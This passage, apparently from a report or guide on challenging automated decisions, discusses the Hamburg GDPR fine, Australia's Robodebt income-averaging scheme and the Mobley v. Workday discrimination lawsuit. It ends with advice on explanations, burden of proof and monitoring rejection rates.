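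Most complaints procedures leave out this last step, perhaps because a complaints team's job is to close complaints. Few people contest decisions, and this step does the most to make up for that.

### The Hamburg fine

In September 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not properly meet its duty to explain.

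The authority fined the company for failing to explain its decisions. The GDPR allows some automated credit decisions, and the company would have been in a much stronger position if it had answered the customers' questions. It would probably also have found out sooner why its system was rejecting good customers. The authority set a lower fine because the company had cooperated and improved its procedures.

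### Robodebt: when people must disprove the claim

The man with the savings account had to send one document. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government treated a system's output as true until the person affected proved otherwise.

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian government system compared the income that benefit claimants had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. Where it lacked details, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and used the result as the person's income for every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The system would record A$1,000 of income for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and calculate that she had been overpaid.

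The government then asked people to explain the difference. People who could not produce payslips, sometimes from years before and from employers that had closed, were left with a debt. Before the automated scheme, officials usually had to get that evidence from employers. The scheme passed this work to people who were much less able to do it.

The scheme raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people, and the government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In a court case in November 2019, the government conceded that it could not base a debt on averaged income alone. It later refunded the money and paid compensation.

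The Royal Commission into Robodebt, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet left this out. The Commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It recommended that when government automates decisions, it should give people plain-language explanations and a clear way to seek review, and allow independent experts to examine the rules and algorithms.

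Claimants had a right to appeal, and some won. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard these appeals ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The department cancelled or recalculated the debts of the people who had won, but it kept using averaging and did not apply the tribunal's reasoning to other people's debts. It also did not appeal, which could have led to a binding court ruling. A lender would do the same on a smaller scale if it approved the man's card but left its rule unchanged.

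Robodebt was an unusually bad case because the method was unlawful from the start and simple arithmetic showed it was wrong. But the burden of proof matters with better systems too. If a lender claims that an applicant has a debt, it should be able to name the creditor and produce the record. The applicant should have to supply only what she can reasonably be expected to have.

### Mobley v. Workday: a challenge through the courts

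Rejected job applicants often can't identify a specific mistake. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through software from Workday, a large American supplier of personnel systems, and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

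Workday argued that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the main claims to continue. She accepted the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of screening applicants. Her reasoning is close to that in the SCHUFA case, in which a supplier's score counted as the decision.

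In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim against Workday proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over can join if they have applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and its tools did not recommend them. The group could be very large, since Workday told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025 the judge ruled that the collective also covers applicants screened with HiredScore, a tool Workday had since bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does.

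A lawsuit can reveal differences in how groups of applicants are treated, which a review of one application can't. The collective's lawyers can ask the court to order Workday to produce the data needed to compare how its tools treated older and younger applicants across many employers.

Lawsuits are also slow. Mobley's earliest applications date from 2017, and eight years later the court was still deciding who could join the case. An employer can make the comparison without waiting for a court order, by calculating its tool's rejection rates for applicants over and under 40 each quarter. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, it can have someone read a sample of the rejected applications.
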